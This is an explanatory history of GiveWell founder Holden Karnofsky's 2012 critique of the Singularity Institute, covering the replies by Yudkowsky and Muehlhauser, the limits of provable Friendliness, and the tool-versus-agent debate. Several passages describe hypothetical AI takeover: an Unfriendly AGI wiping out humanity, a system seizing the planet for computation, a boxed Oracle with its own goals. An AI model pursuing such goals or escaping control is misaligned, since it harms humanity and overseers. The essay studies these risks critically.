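# GiveWell's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute and the later reversal on AI risk

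## Who assessed whom, and how did the 2012 critique come about?

GiveWell is an American non-profit that researches charities and recommends some of them to donors. In May 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long essay explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (SI), a small Californian charity. SI's staff believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could wipe out humanity, and they wanted to work out how to build one that would not. By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that had grown out of GiveWell. In May of that year it made the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

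Karnofsky had already written in 2010 that the risks of AI were enormous, so those two dates don't mark a simple change of mind about whether AI is dangerous. The 2012 essay attacked the organisation that warned of those risks and the arguments its staff gave. A person can think AI dangerous and still think a particular charity is badly run or its theory is useless.

### The charity evaluator and the institute

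Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld came to philanthropy from finance, as part of a group of eight friends who spent their spare time researching where to donate. Charities rarely published useful information, and private foundations refused to share what they had. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the two men left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began working on the search full-time. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky described their early standard as "proven, cost-effective, scalable". In practice, that favoured international aid, where evaluators can count the tuberculosis cases a programme prevents.

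Nobody could count anything like that at SI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and essayist, co-founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is why older documents call it "SIAI". The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky was best known for the Sequences, a collection of essays on rational thinking of more than a million words, whose readers were on the discussion site LessWrong.

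By early 2011 SI was spending about $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. These rough figures come from Karnofsky's (2011) notes on his interviews with people at the institute. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the president, Michael Vassar, about $60,000, while a few researchers got room, board and $1,500 a month. The staff ran a visiting-fellows programme and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which made a small profit. They also worked on theory, and one of their main questions was how a program could keep rewriting its own source code without changing its overall goal.

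In 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become an SI donor, argued the institute's case to Karnofsky at length. Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as a research fellow that September and became its executive director in November. He had been in charge for about six months when most of the job of answering Karnofsky fell to him.

### From first contact to GiveWell Labs

Karnofsky first heard SI's ideas in 2007, from people in the circle that later became the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2016 he told Open Philanthropy readers that he had found the subject fascinating. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge SI's ideas, and he was influenced most by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed them.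 He took this as a sign that strong counterarguments existed, even if he did not know what they were.

A recollection nine years later could have tidied things up, but what Karnofsky wrote at the time agrees with it reasonably well. In March 2010 a reader asked about "existential risk", meaning threats of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster, in the comments under GiveWell's *A proposal for donors interested in causes/charities we haven't covered*. Karnofsky replied with six sets of questions for any charity in that field:

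1. What is the risk, how likely is it, and how much harm could it do?
2. Is this the right time to start working on it?
3. Who else is working on it?
4. What will the organisation do, and by what roadmap can outsiders track its progress?
5. What would it do with more money?
6. If it has to beat other organisations, which skills and backgrounds among its staff suggest that it can?

He thought SI's answers about the risk, the timing and the other groups in the field were strong overall, but SI had not satisfied him about the plan, the money or the staff, even in private conversation.

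Three months later, Karnofsky published much the same verdict in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit*. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion. He did not think SI was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He intended to learn more and was open to changing his mind in either direction. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he still held that position, Karnofsky reaffirmed all three points.

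Donors kept asking in the meantime, and some offered donations that depended on the answer. Sinick (2010), in *Transparency and Accountability*, a LessWrong post critical of SI, promised the institute $2,000 if GiveWell gave it a two-star rating within a year for donors interested in existential risk. A reply on SI's behalf said the institute was very interested in "the GiveWell stamp of approval". It also conceded that GiveWell did not know how to evaluate work on existential risk objectively, and that SI did not know how to do so either, at least directly.

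This led to the February 2011 interview. Karnofsky told SI that he agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that a hostile superintelligence threatened human existence and that a benign one, if built first, would be astronomically beneficial. But he was "a pretty long way from sold" on the team and the approach. SI said it had no immediate plans for more funding, so it was not really asking GiveWell to send it new donors at that point. Its representatives later indicated that it could use more money.

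Karnofsky then wanted to talk to Tallinn. The two spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged long emails, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published in edited form. Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where looking for a cure at a less than ideal time is still better than doing nothing. Karnofsky thought SI's researchers were working too far ahead of the technology, like people designing Facebook before the Internet existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and agreed with Karnofsky. He suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were concepts too vague to apply to whatever actually happened.

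In one of the emails, Karnofsky compared the AI he had in mind to Google Maps, which proposes a route but doesn't drive the car. A year later, that comparison became the core of his distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. He attributed his disagreement with Tallinn less to computer science than to philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and to intuitions about how people would use AI. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a LessWrong post, reproduced these remarks.

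Until September 2011, GiveWell could have turned SI away simply because it fell outside the areas of focus GiveWell had declared in advance. On 8 September, Karnofsky (2011), in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, introduced a new arm of GiveWell's research that would consider any giving opportunity, in any form and any sector. GiveWell would put about a quarter of its research time into it, and donors had committed at least $1 million before anyone knew where the money would go. Karnofsky had been thinking about the idea since February or March, when he also began to look harder at SI, still mostly in his own time. He was not entirely sure afterwards why he had looked harder at SI, but his best guesses were the planning of GiveWell Labs and the growing number of people who asked him about donating to SI.

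### SI's argument in six steps

In his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky began his case by restating SI's reasoning as a chain of six claims. He worded them from his own impression of what SI believed, and complained that SI's public arguments were too vague for a tight rebuttal.

In this debate, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. A utility function is a rule that scores every possible state of the world, so a system that has one can aim for the highest score.

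| SI's claim, as Karnofsky restated it | Where he or others could object |
|---|---|
| 1. There is some chance that someone will create an AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. | AGI may be too far off to matter yet, and it may not arrive in one sudden jump. |
| 2. The AGI will probably have a utility function and will act to maximise it. | Ordinary software does not work like this. An AGI could calculate the best action and merely show it to a person. |
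| 3. The AGI will be powerful enough to reshape the world, and humans will be unable to stop it. | It may not be that powerful. |
| 4. Its utility function must therefore be "Friendly", that is, reasonably in harmony with what humans want. An "Unfriendly" AGI would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse. | An Unfriendly AGI might prefer to negotiate with people. |
| 5. Without great care the function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible. | Programmers tend to call software intelligent when it does what they want, so successful AI may turn out friendly anyway. |
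| 6. Someone must therefore develop a theory of Friendliness in time for the first strong AGI. | A theory that nobody can test would probably fail, and later technology may make it irrelevant. |

Karnofsky based his case on three of these doubts: that an AGI built to a supposedly Friendly design would still be extraordinarily dangerous, that SI had neglected the difference between tools and agents, and that SI's scenario needed too many specific things to go a particular way. He also mentioned uncertainty about when AGI would arrive, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack humans, but wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found SI's case strong enough to warrant investment. This was a significant concession, since a reader inclined to dismiss SI in 2012 would probably have started with those points.

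### The essay of May 2012

Karnofsky posted the essay on LessWrong rather than the GiveWell blog because he thought everyone who would care about it would see it there. He made clear that GiveWell as an organisation stood behind the decision not to recommend SI, but that the specific arguments were his alone. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion but had not necessarily worked through each step.

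Muehlhauser read a draft before Karnofsky published the critique, and replied that he generally agreed with it. He said the complaints were either correct, especially those about SI's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by SI in clear writing. Karnofsky took this as a significant mark in SI's favour. Amodei and Hassenfeld also read a draft, as did Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Open Philanthropy, and Cari Tuna, whose foundation would become Open Philanthropy's main funder.

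Karnofsky nevertheless argued that SI's reasoning, if people accepted it, would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. He also saw several signs that SI was ineffective, and thought that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating. But he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and it was on GiveWell Labs' working agenda. He advised donors committed to that cause to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor chooses where to send them, and to wait for something better than SI.

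He hoped for one of three results, or some mixture:

- New arguments might persuade him that SI was an outstanding place to give, in which case he would probably try to raise money for it.
- SI might accept the objections and, within a few years, become a better organisation.
- SI might fail to change while its supporters came to agree with him, so that it lost funding and the money went to other ways of doing good.

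Karnofsky thought any of these would be good for SI's mission, whether or not it was good for SI. His list is a little too optimistic because it leaves out the case in which the objections were wrong and donors believed them anyway. He addressed that case only by saying that the merits of the arguments would "hopefully" decide the outcome.

Karnofsky said that comments alone were unlikely to change his mind, but he promised to read a reply of up to 50,000 words if SI authorised it. Yudkowsky responded on tool AI in June 2012, and Muehlhauser (2012) followed in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. Muehlhauser still considered SI an important target for philanthropy and described Karnofsky as "capable of changing his mind about Big Things like this".

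### Who later reversed

Both organisations soon changed their names, which makes the later record confusing. In December 2012, SI sold its conference to the unrelated Singularity University and agreed to stop using a name so close to the buyer's. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that the new name also suited a shift towards technical research, now that a separate group had taken over its rationality training.

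Karnofsky kept talking to the institute. In October 2013 he met with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky and admitted that he and his friends often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) contains a transcript of the meeting.

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, and GiveWell added a note of the change to its old announcement on 27 August 2014. The project was a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell (2017) dates the project's independence from GiveWell to June 2017. Since then the two organisations have had separate staff, money and governing bodies, though each has a board seat for the other's leadership. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

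Open Philanthropy was still formally part of GiveWell when it made AI risk a priority in May 2016. Saying that GiveWell changed its mind is therefore technically correct but misleading, because the people who changed course were Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy's staff. GiveWell's charity recommendations, for which most donors knew it, did not move to AI.

### Chronology, 2007–2016

| Date | Event |
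|---|---|
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell. Karnofsky first hears of SI's ideas. |
| March 2010 | Karnofsky lists six sets of questions for existential-risk charities and finds SI's answers half convincing. |
| June 2010 | On the GiveWell blog he calls AI's risks enormous and SI a weak opportunity for donors. |
| February 2011 | He interviews SI. |
| May 2011 | He debates AI risk with Tallinn by phone and email. |
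| September 2011 | GiveWell Labs opens to any cause. |
| November 2011 | Muehlhauser becomes SI's executive director. |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes the critique on LessWrong. |
| June and July 2012 | Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser reply. |
| January 2013 | SI becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). |
| October 2013 | Karnofsky meets Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to discuss MIRI's strategy. |
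| January 2014 | GiveWell Labs begins a first, shallow investigation of AI risk. |
| August 2014 | GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project. |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy helps to fund a round of AI safety research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes risks from advanced AI a major priority. |
| September 2016 | Karnofsky publishes his account of how his views changed. |

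## Could a theory of "Friendly" AI have made a superintelligence safe?

The last of SI's six claims was that someone must work out a theory of Friendliness before the first strong AGI exists. Karnofsky doubted that such a theory would help. His first objection was that an AGI built on it would still cause a catastrophe, and his third was that AI would develop in a way the theory didn't apply to. He thought each was more than 90% likely.

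### A proof that 100 experts have checked

In his first objection, Karnofsky imagined that SI had built an AGI and written a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly. SI believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. In this scenario, SI then switched the AGI on and let it reshape the world. Karnofsky thought the result was more than 90% likely to be about as bad as what an Unfriendly AGI would produce.

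Karnofsky had held a version of this view for at least a year. In the emails he and Tallinn published, he wrote that he wouldn't trust research on "friendliness" even if it were available to him. He thought an AGI might rewrite itself beyond recognition, and he doubted that anyone could realistically be confident enough in the result, however thoroughly people had checked the original algorithm.

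Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, a programmer with a background in cryptography, and said that it understated the risks. Between them, the two men described four ways in which a Friendly design could fail:

1. The proof contains an error that nobody noticed.
2. The proof is valid, but its formal definition of "safe" does not match what the programmers meant.
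3. The definition matches what they meant, but their values lead to a catastrophe that they did not foresee.
4. The goals are fine, but the AGI has a flawed model of the world. Its starting assumptions may be wrong, for instance, and nobody finds out until it has already changed its surroundings a great deal.

Most discussion of Friendly AI was about how to get human values into a machine accurately, but accuracy doesn't help if the values are bad. If the most capable people of 1700 had written down their values without mistakes, many of them would have written values that allowed slavery.

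Karnofsky expected other failures he hadn't thought of. He also argued that if human values are a tiny subset of what is possible, as SI claimed, then a small error in any of these places would probably be fatal. His main intuition was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". SI would be placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without first testing the theory by experiment.

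A rough calculation, which Karnofsky did not make, helps show whether his 90% chance of failure is reasonable. Suppose that the design has to avoid all four failures and that they are independent. If the team has a 56% chance of avoiding each one, its overall chance of success is about 10%, which is Karnofsky's figure. If it has a 90% chance of avoiding each one, its overall chance is about 66%. So Karnofsky's figure requires the odds of avoiding each failure to be only slightly better than even after 100 experts have looked for mistakes, unless much of the risk comes from failures he hadn't thought of. That is a strong claim, though not an absurd one for a problem nobody has ever solved.

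### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure" when someone has stated its security requirements formally and proved that the scheme meets them. Dai pointed out that such schemes often turn out to be insecure, even after decades of research into how to do the proofs. He thought a proof of Friendliness would be harder to get right, probably much harder, and that nobody would have decades to refine the method. Dai had published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. *Provable Security in the Real World* (Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, 2011), the review he recommended, points out that protocols can be vulnerable to attacks outside the scope of the formal analysis.

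SI, by then renamed MIRI, later made the same comparison in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), which gives examples of the first two failures on the list. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only by factoring a very large number, which people assume (but have not proved) to be impractically hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that the system became much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's proof was correct, but his definition of security left out this kind of attack.

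In another case the proof itself was wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature in 2007 with a four-page proof of a key theorem. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break.

A more striking example came after the debate. OCB2 is an encryption method meant to keep messages secret and reveal tampering. It became part of an international standard in 2009, and cryptographers had studied it extensively and widely trusted it because of its security proofs. Then Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how to forge messages after seeing a single encryption. A year later Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), in a longer paper with the same title, added attacks on secrecy. One of OCB2's components was secure only under certain technical restrictions, which the design did not always follow. Nobody published this flaw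 for about 15 years, which suggests that Karnofsky's 100 experts might also miss a serious error.

These cases support his doubt better than they support his number. Many schemes proven secure have not been broken, and neither Dai nor Karnofsky offered a failure rate near nine in ten. One LessWrong reader also asked why cryptography was the right comparison, since proofs that an ordinary algorithm is correct seem to fail less often. The reply was that programmers can test algorithms and discard the bad ones before attempting a proof, and that "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Friendliness looks even harder to test and define than security. People could also stop using OCB2 when it broke, but they might not be able to stop a superintelligence after its safety proof failed.

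### What the proof was supposed to prove

Yudkowsky suspected that Karnofsky was attacking a caricature in which programmers prove a theorem and then feel safe. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he wrote that if this was the plan, a 90% chance of doom was an understatement. He argued that an AI pursuing most goals that look plausible at first glance would kill everyone, that proving it will stick to such a goal doesn't help, and that most of the work lay in choosing the right thing to prove.

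The proof had the narrower purpose of showing that an AGI's goals would survive changes to its own code. SI expected an AGI to improve itself by rewriting its code many times, and each rewrite could corrupt its goals. If each rewrite carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, the original goals would survive 1,000 rewrites with a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and 10,000 rewrites with a probability below 0.01%. It would be hard to get the risk per rewrite low enough by testing alone. But the steps in a valid proof don't each add a new risk. In a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI reprinted, Yudkowsky explained that if the underlying axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

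So Yudkowsky regarded proof as necessary but not sufficient. MIRI later wrote, "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely wouldn't. It did not expect to verify a whole AGI formally, and suggested that perhaps only the top layer, which controls the rest, would need to be simple enough for proofs. MIRI said at first that it could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly". A year later it added several passages that a reader had found, including one from 2008 about "provably correct Friendly AI". Karnofsky may have misread the plan, but passages like these gave him some reason to.

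Yudkowsky also challenged Karnofsky's estimate of a 90% chance of failure. He asked how Karnofsky could know this if he had allowed for a great effort to choose the right theorem and for designs that would detect some of their own errors. Yudkowsky wrote that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, but not trillions, that people want a limited number of things, and that the traps are deep and subtle but not endless. To be 90% sure of failure in advance, he argued, Karnofsky would have to know something that all the intelligent people working on the problem would miss.

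This is a good answer to the claim that the problem is beyond human ability, for which Karnofsky gave little evidence. It is a weaker answer to the scenario he described, because a finite problem can still be too hard for the people working on it to solve in the time they have. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong, but Karnofsky was worried about that very penalty.

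In his July reply, Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and gave more reasons to think so. An AGI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what the world is made of. The idea might even be incoherent, because although human brains show that general intelligence is possible, nothing shows that an agent can stably optimise the world according to a fixed set of preferences.

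### Is a 90% chance of failure a reason to stop?

In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion thread from the day of the critique, the first person to reply argued that if everyone agreed Friendliness was this hard, the objection could just as well be a reason to work on it. They thought not trying would almost certainly lead to an Unfriendly AI, while trying gave humanity some chance.

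The value of a theory of Friendliness depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 99% without the theory and 92% with it. The theory then prevents a catastrophe in 7 cases out of 100, which would make it among the most valuable research ever done. But if a slower approach with a lot of testing would have reduced the risk to 30%, persuading people to rely on the theory instead would be a terrible mistake. Karnofsky's 90% is the same in both cases, so a donor can't decide what to do from that figure alone.

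In his second objection, Karnofsky argued that an AI that only gives advice would be a better approach. Muehlhauser therefore argued that the first objection depended on the second. If advisory AI was not much safer, he said, the first objection left only the claim that theory could reduce risk to a limited extent, which SI had always said. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought SI was promoting a particular approach that was highly dangerous, and that there might be other safe approaches that SI hadn't thought of or that later tools would make possible.

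The first objection depends on there being some safer alternative, but not necessarily the one Karnofsky proposed. That makes it harder to refute, but also rather vague. Muehlhauser could reasonably answer that comparing approaches was one of the jobs he wanted SI's researchers to do.

This point had already come up in the 2011 phone call, when Tallinn said it was as though they were trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei answered that the bomb might look very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky thought that people who knew nothing about bombs couldn't much help a bomb squad that might or might not be coming.

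Some readers feared more specifically that a near miss could be worse than a complete miss. An AI with no interest in humans would probably kill them, but one whose designers had tried to give it human values and got something backwards might keep people alive in terrible conditions. One participant in the LessWrong thread replied that only a rather specific error would do this, while another thought the easiest way to build an evil AI was to aim for a Friendly one and get a sign wrong. Muehlhauser took the possibility seriously. In the October 2013 meeting (Open Philanthropy has the transcript), he said he hoped technical research would reveal how many such outcomes lie close to a Friendly design. If there are many, a half-successful theory could do more harm than no theory, and the simple argument that trying is better than not trying fails.

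### Would the theory ever be relevant?

Karnofsky's third objection was that SI's scenario required too many specific things to happen. In particular, he thought the theory would matter only if AI jumped suddenly to general intelligence. Computers already far outdid humans in some areas, and the number of those areas was growing steadily. He had seen no public argument that a jump was likely.

One alternative was that specialised AI would change the world first. Karnofsky expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, a human working with a computer would surpass unaided humans before a computer did so alone. In the 2011 emails he described two ways such a team could make SI's work obsolete. It might develop overwhelming weapons and stop everyone else from building AI, or it might study SI's questions and quickly find everything SI had found and far more. SI's work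 would matter only if an AI that was self-improving, competent in every field and able to act on its own arrived before any such team. Karnofsky found this hard to imagine. Tallinn thought narrow AI had a nontrivial chance of preventing AGI, but one well under 50%.

The other possibility was that a jump would happen but the AI would turn out Friendly anyway. Programmers usually use the same test for whether a program is intelligent and whether it does what they want. Karnofsky had the impression that the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, could judge its intelligence only by checking its answers against those of a well-informed person. The test for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was whether it helped people. If "intelligent" in practice means "does things that seem good to the programmer", a successful AGI project might produce a friendly machine without any special theory.

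Karnofsky gave only a few lines to the doubts he did not consider decisive, about AGI's timing, power and hostility. He added that other threats to humanity might be closer, and he compared an Unfriendly AGI's dealings with humans to humans' dealings with mosquitoes. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to eradicate them from at least some places, but haven't managed it and might well prefer an honest deal if mosquitoes could make one.

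Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood what a Friendly AI team was for. The team would consist of experts in how mathematical structures affect the things humans value, and they would keep checking which research was likely to stay relevant rather than work on one design for 30 years whatever else happened. He also said the case for such a team did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people like, and that research could improve the odds. Some of that research might take a long time, so he thought people should start now.

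This version requires fewer claims to all be true, as Muehlhauser said, and is considerably more convincing. But it supports having somebody study AI risk, which Karnofsky had already called a promising area. It gives much less support to the theory of Friendliness he was criticising. Muehlhauser answered the objection partly by broadening SI's mission.

### Do the two 90% figures fit together?

Karnofsky's two figures are compatible, even though one seems to imply that Friendliness is almost impossible and the other that it may need no special effort, because they are probabilities of different things. The first is the chance of catastrophe if SI builds an all-powerful AGI, believes it has proved the AGI Friendly and switches it on without experiments. The second is the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals turns out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.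 The first applies mainly to futures in which the distinction does matter, and Karnofsky can think both that such a future is unlikely and that it would go badly.

If both figures are right, the distinction matters in fewer than 10% of futures, and a theoretically Friendly AGI succeeds in fewer than 10% of those. SI's theory would then have less than a 1% chance of working as SI hoped, even before accounting for the chance that somebody else builds an AGI first. This estimate is rough, since both numbers were guesses and the theory might help in some other way. But it explains why Karnofsky thought SI's work would most likely be irrelevant, and that any effect it did have would probably be harmful.

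Neither figure is an estimate of how dangerous AI is. The second includes futures in which AI is safe and futures in which people with powerful tools take over the world. Someone could accept the second figure and still rank AI as the greatest threat to humanity.

The two objections are still in some tension. Karnofsky suggested that ordinary software development may make AI friendly without anyone planning it, yet he doubted that the best team in the world could do so deliberately. These views are compatible because ordinary programmers can run a program, see what is wrong and fix it, while SI's imagined team had to be right before it started. In the thread on the first objection, one reader protested that nobody had ever proposed skipping testing, and that doing so would be very silly. If that is right, the 90% figure applies to a plan that SI would not have followed.

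### From proof to experiment

At the October 2013 meeting, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, asked Yudkowsky why he preferred theorem-proving to statistical testing. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees when their assumptions held. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, the next draw from it will probably be fine. But a real-world trial after 10,000 simulated ones is not a draw from the same barrel, and a superintelligence would face conditions that no earlier test had covered. He didn't believe testing could give a superintelligence even a 90% chance of working.

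Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and build in spare hardware. Steinhardt answered that space is a convenient environment because there isn't much in it, and that formal proof alone would not be enough in a more complicated one. Nobody in the discussion was defending proof without tests. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a LessWrong post, had similarly concluded that people would introduce errors and compromises when they built a provably Friendly design, so it would need the same safeguards as an unproven one.

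They disagreed more sharply about when developers had to build safety into the design. Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to such a system afterwards. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, and that more technical work on safety would let developers add it later.

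Developers have since taken the route that Yudkowsky distrusted. Chatbot companies train a neural network on a huge amount of text, train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, then test it and correct the problems they find, often after millions of people have started using it. They do not write down a utility function and prove that it is Friendly. Karnofsky was right that the work would proceed by experiment, but less right that the underlying distinction would probably stop mattering. Researchers rarely say "Friendly" any more, but whether an AI system has the goals its makers intended is now the central question in the field of AI alignment. Capability and helpfulness have also proved easier to separate than they seemed to be in Watson and Siri, since a model that has only learned to predict text needs further training before it reliably follows instructions.

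None of this refutes Yudkowsky's point about the barrel. Developers can learn from failures only while those failures are survivable, and good behaviour in today's tests is limited evidence of how a much more powerful system would behave in a new situation.

Proof still has advocates, partly for this reason. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes building proof requirements into the infrastructure around AI. Data-centre chips would not run a program without a safety certificate, and machines that make DNA would not operate without a proof of safety. This requires less than proving that an AGI shares human values, and a computer can check the proofs, which should make an unnoticed error in the reasoning much less likely. But somebody still has to define formally which DNA is "safe for humans", and checking a proof cannot show that the definition is right.

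## Is an AI that only advises safer than one that acts?

Karnofsky's second objection was that SI had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He thought an AGI could work out the best thing to do and show its answer to a person, who would then decide whether to act on it. He called this a "tool", and an AI that carries out its own answer an "agent". If he was right, SI was putting its effort into the more dangerous of two designs and encouraging others to do the same.

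### Calculate and display, or calculate and execute

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example. The software compares routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky knew that a mathematician can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. But the program doesn't choose its actions to maximize such a function, so nothing would lead it to trick users into taking a particular road.

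Karnofsky then described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and the other options that scored well. An agent instead carries out the action. The tool has no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe it as wanting something.

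If programmers can separate working out the best action from carrying it out, they can write software that reports the action instead of taking it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with most or all modern software. Watson, for example, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky also suspected, less confidently, that intelligence itself involves considering and scoring several actions before doing any of them. Some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain without understanding it, might not allow this separation. But he pointed out that most of those routes would leave no place for a theory of Friendliness either.

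People at SI had discussed a similar-sounding idea called Oracle AI. In most accounts Karnofsky had seen, an Oracle is an Unfriendly AI in a box. It has its own goals, and its makers hope to keep it confined while they get answers from it. In another version, they design its goals so carefully that it wants to answer helpfully, which is probably about as hard as making a Friendly AI. Karnofsky's tool has no goals, so its makers don't have to confine it or get its goals right. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

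Karnofsky's proposal left room for building an agent later. He thought a tool might help so much in studying Friendliness that it would make all the earlier theory pointless, and that researchers could use the tool to test a utility function before giving it to an agent. So he and SI disagreed partly about the order of the work. SI wanted to develop the theory before building the AGI, while Karnofsky wanted to build a tool first and then run experiments.

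Karnofsky was bothered that SI had written so little about AI that only advises. People had referred him to a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which raised the idea of a machine that only answers questions and then, on its dangers, cited another paper that assumed the machine would be an agent in a box. People also referred him to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro on the goals an AGI would probably have, but Omohundro's definition of AI included having goals and acting on them.

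Yudkowsky had come closest to answering the tool argument in an earlier essay. He argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and find one good answer among an enormous number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and it doesn't explain why Google Maps is harmless. Muehlhauser thought the tool argument was wrong but admitted that SI had not answered it clearly in writing.

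### Three replies he expected

Many of SI's supporters expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and they thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He argued that programmers could let a tool rewrite itself a fixed number of times, or until it reached a set level of intelligence, and end up with a better tool. He also thought that any software capable of such self-improvement would probably already be intelligent enough to be extremely useful as a tool.

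Another worry was that a tool might need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered that his tool would treat its existing data as fixed. It might have a short list of safe actions, such as running a Google search, and otherwise it would recommend what data to collect and how. People could stop reviewing a certain kind of request once they had seen that it was always fine.

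The last worry was that a team might build an agent to beat its rivals, because an agent would gain power faster than a tool. Karnofsky replied that it is common sense not to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure it will be helpful. He argued that a programmer greedy enough to ignore this would also ignore any theory of Friendliness, because it would slow the project down. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

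This last reply is the weakest of the three because it holds only if everyone who would release an agent is reckless. A careful team that drops one review step after another, as Karnofsky recommended for data collection, will also end up with software that acts by itself. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong thread on this part of the essay, one participant listed autopilots, automatic cars, trading algorithms and pacemakers. People let these machines act because the machines are faster or better than they are, and usually not out of greed or shortsightedness.

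Another participant thought that asking everyone to build only tools was like asking physicists before the atomic bomb to work on something less destructive. A third replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, so people don't build every terrible thing they can think of. But he or she admitted that such a bomb needs a huge industrial effort and political support, while an agent might need only a powerful computer and someone who knows how to write it.

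### The program in the emails to Tallinn

Karnofsky had worked out most of this a year earlier, in a call with Tallinn published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions shouldn't simply report them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might be dangerous, because a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check the answer.

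Three days later Karnofsky emailed a program of two lines. The first line predicted what would follow from a hypothetical action, and the second printed the prediction. On 18 May he sent a fuller version, which works as follows:

1. Read the user's request and turn it into a utility function.
2. Take the next action from a list of all possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of that action from a fixed set of data.
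4. Score the predicted outcome.
5. If the score is the highest so far, remember the action. Go back to line 2 until no actions are left.
6. Report the winning action, with predictions for different times and conditions.

The program searches a list of actions A for the action a that maximizes U(f(a, D)), where D is the data, f is the prediction function and U is the utility function. Its last line reports that action. A programmer would only have to change "report" to "execute" in that line to turn the tool into an agent.

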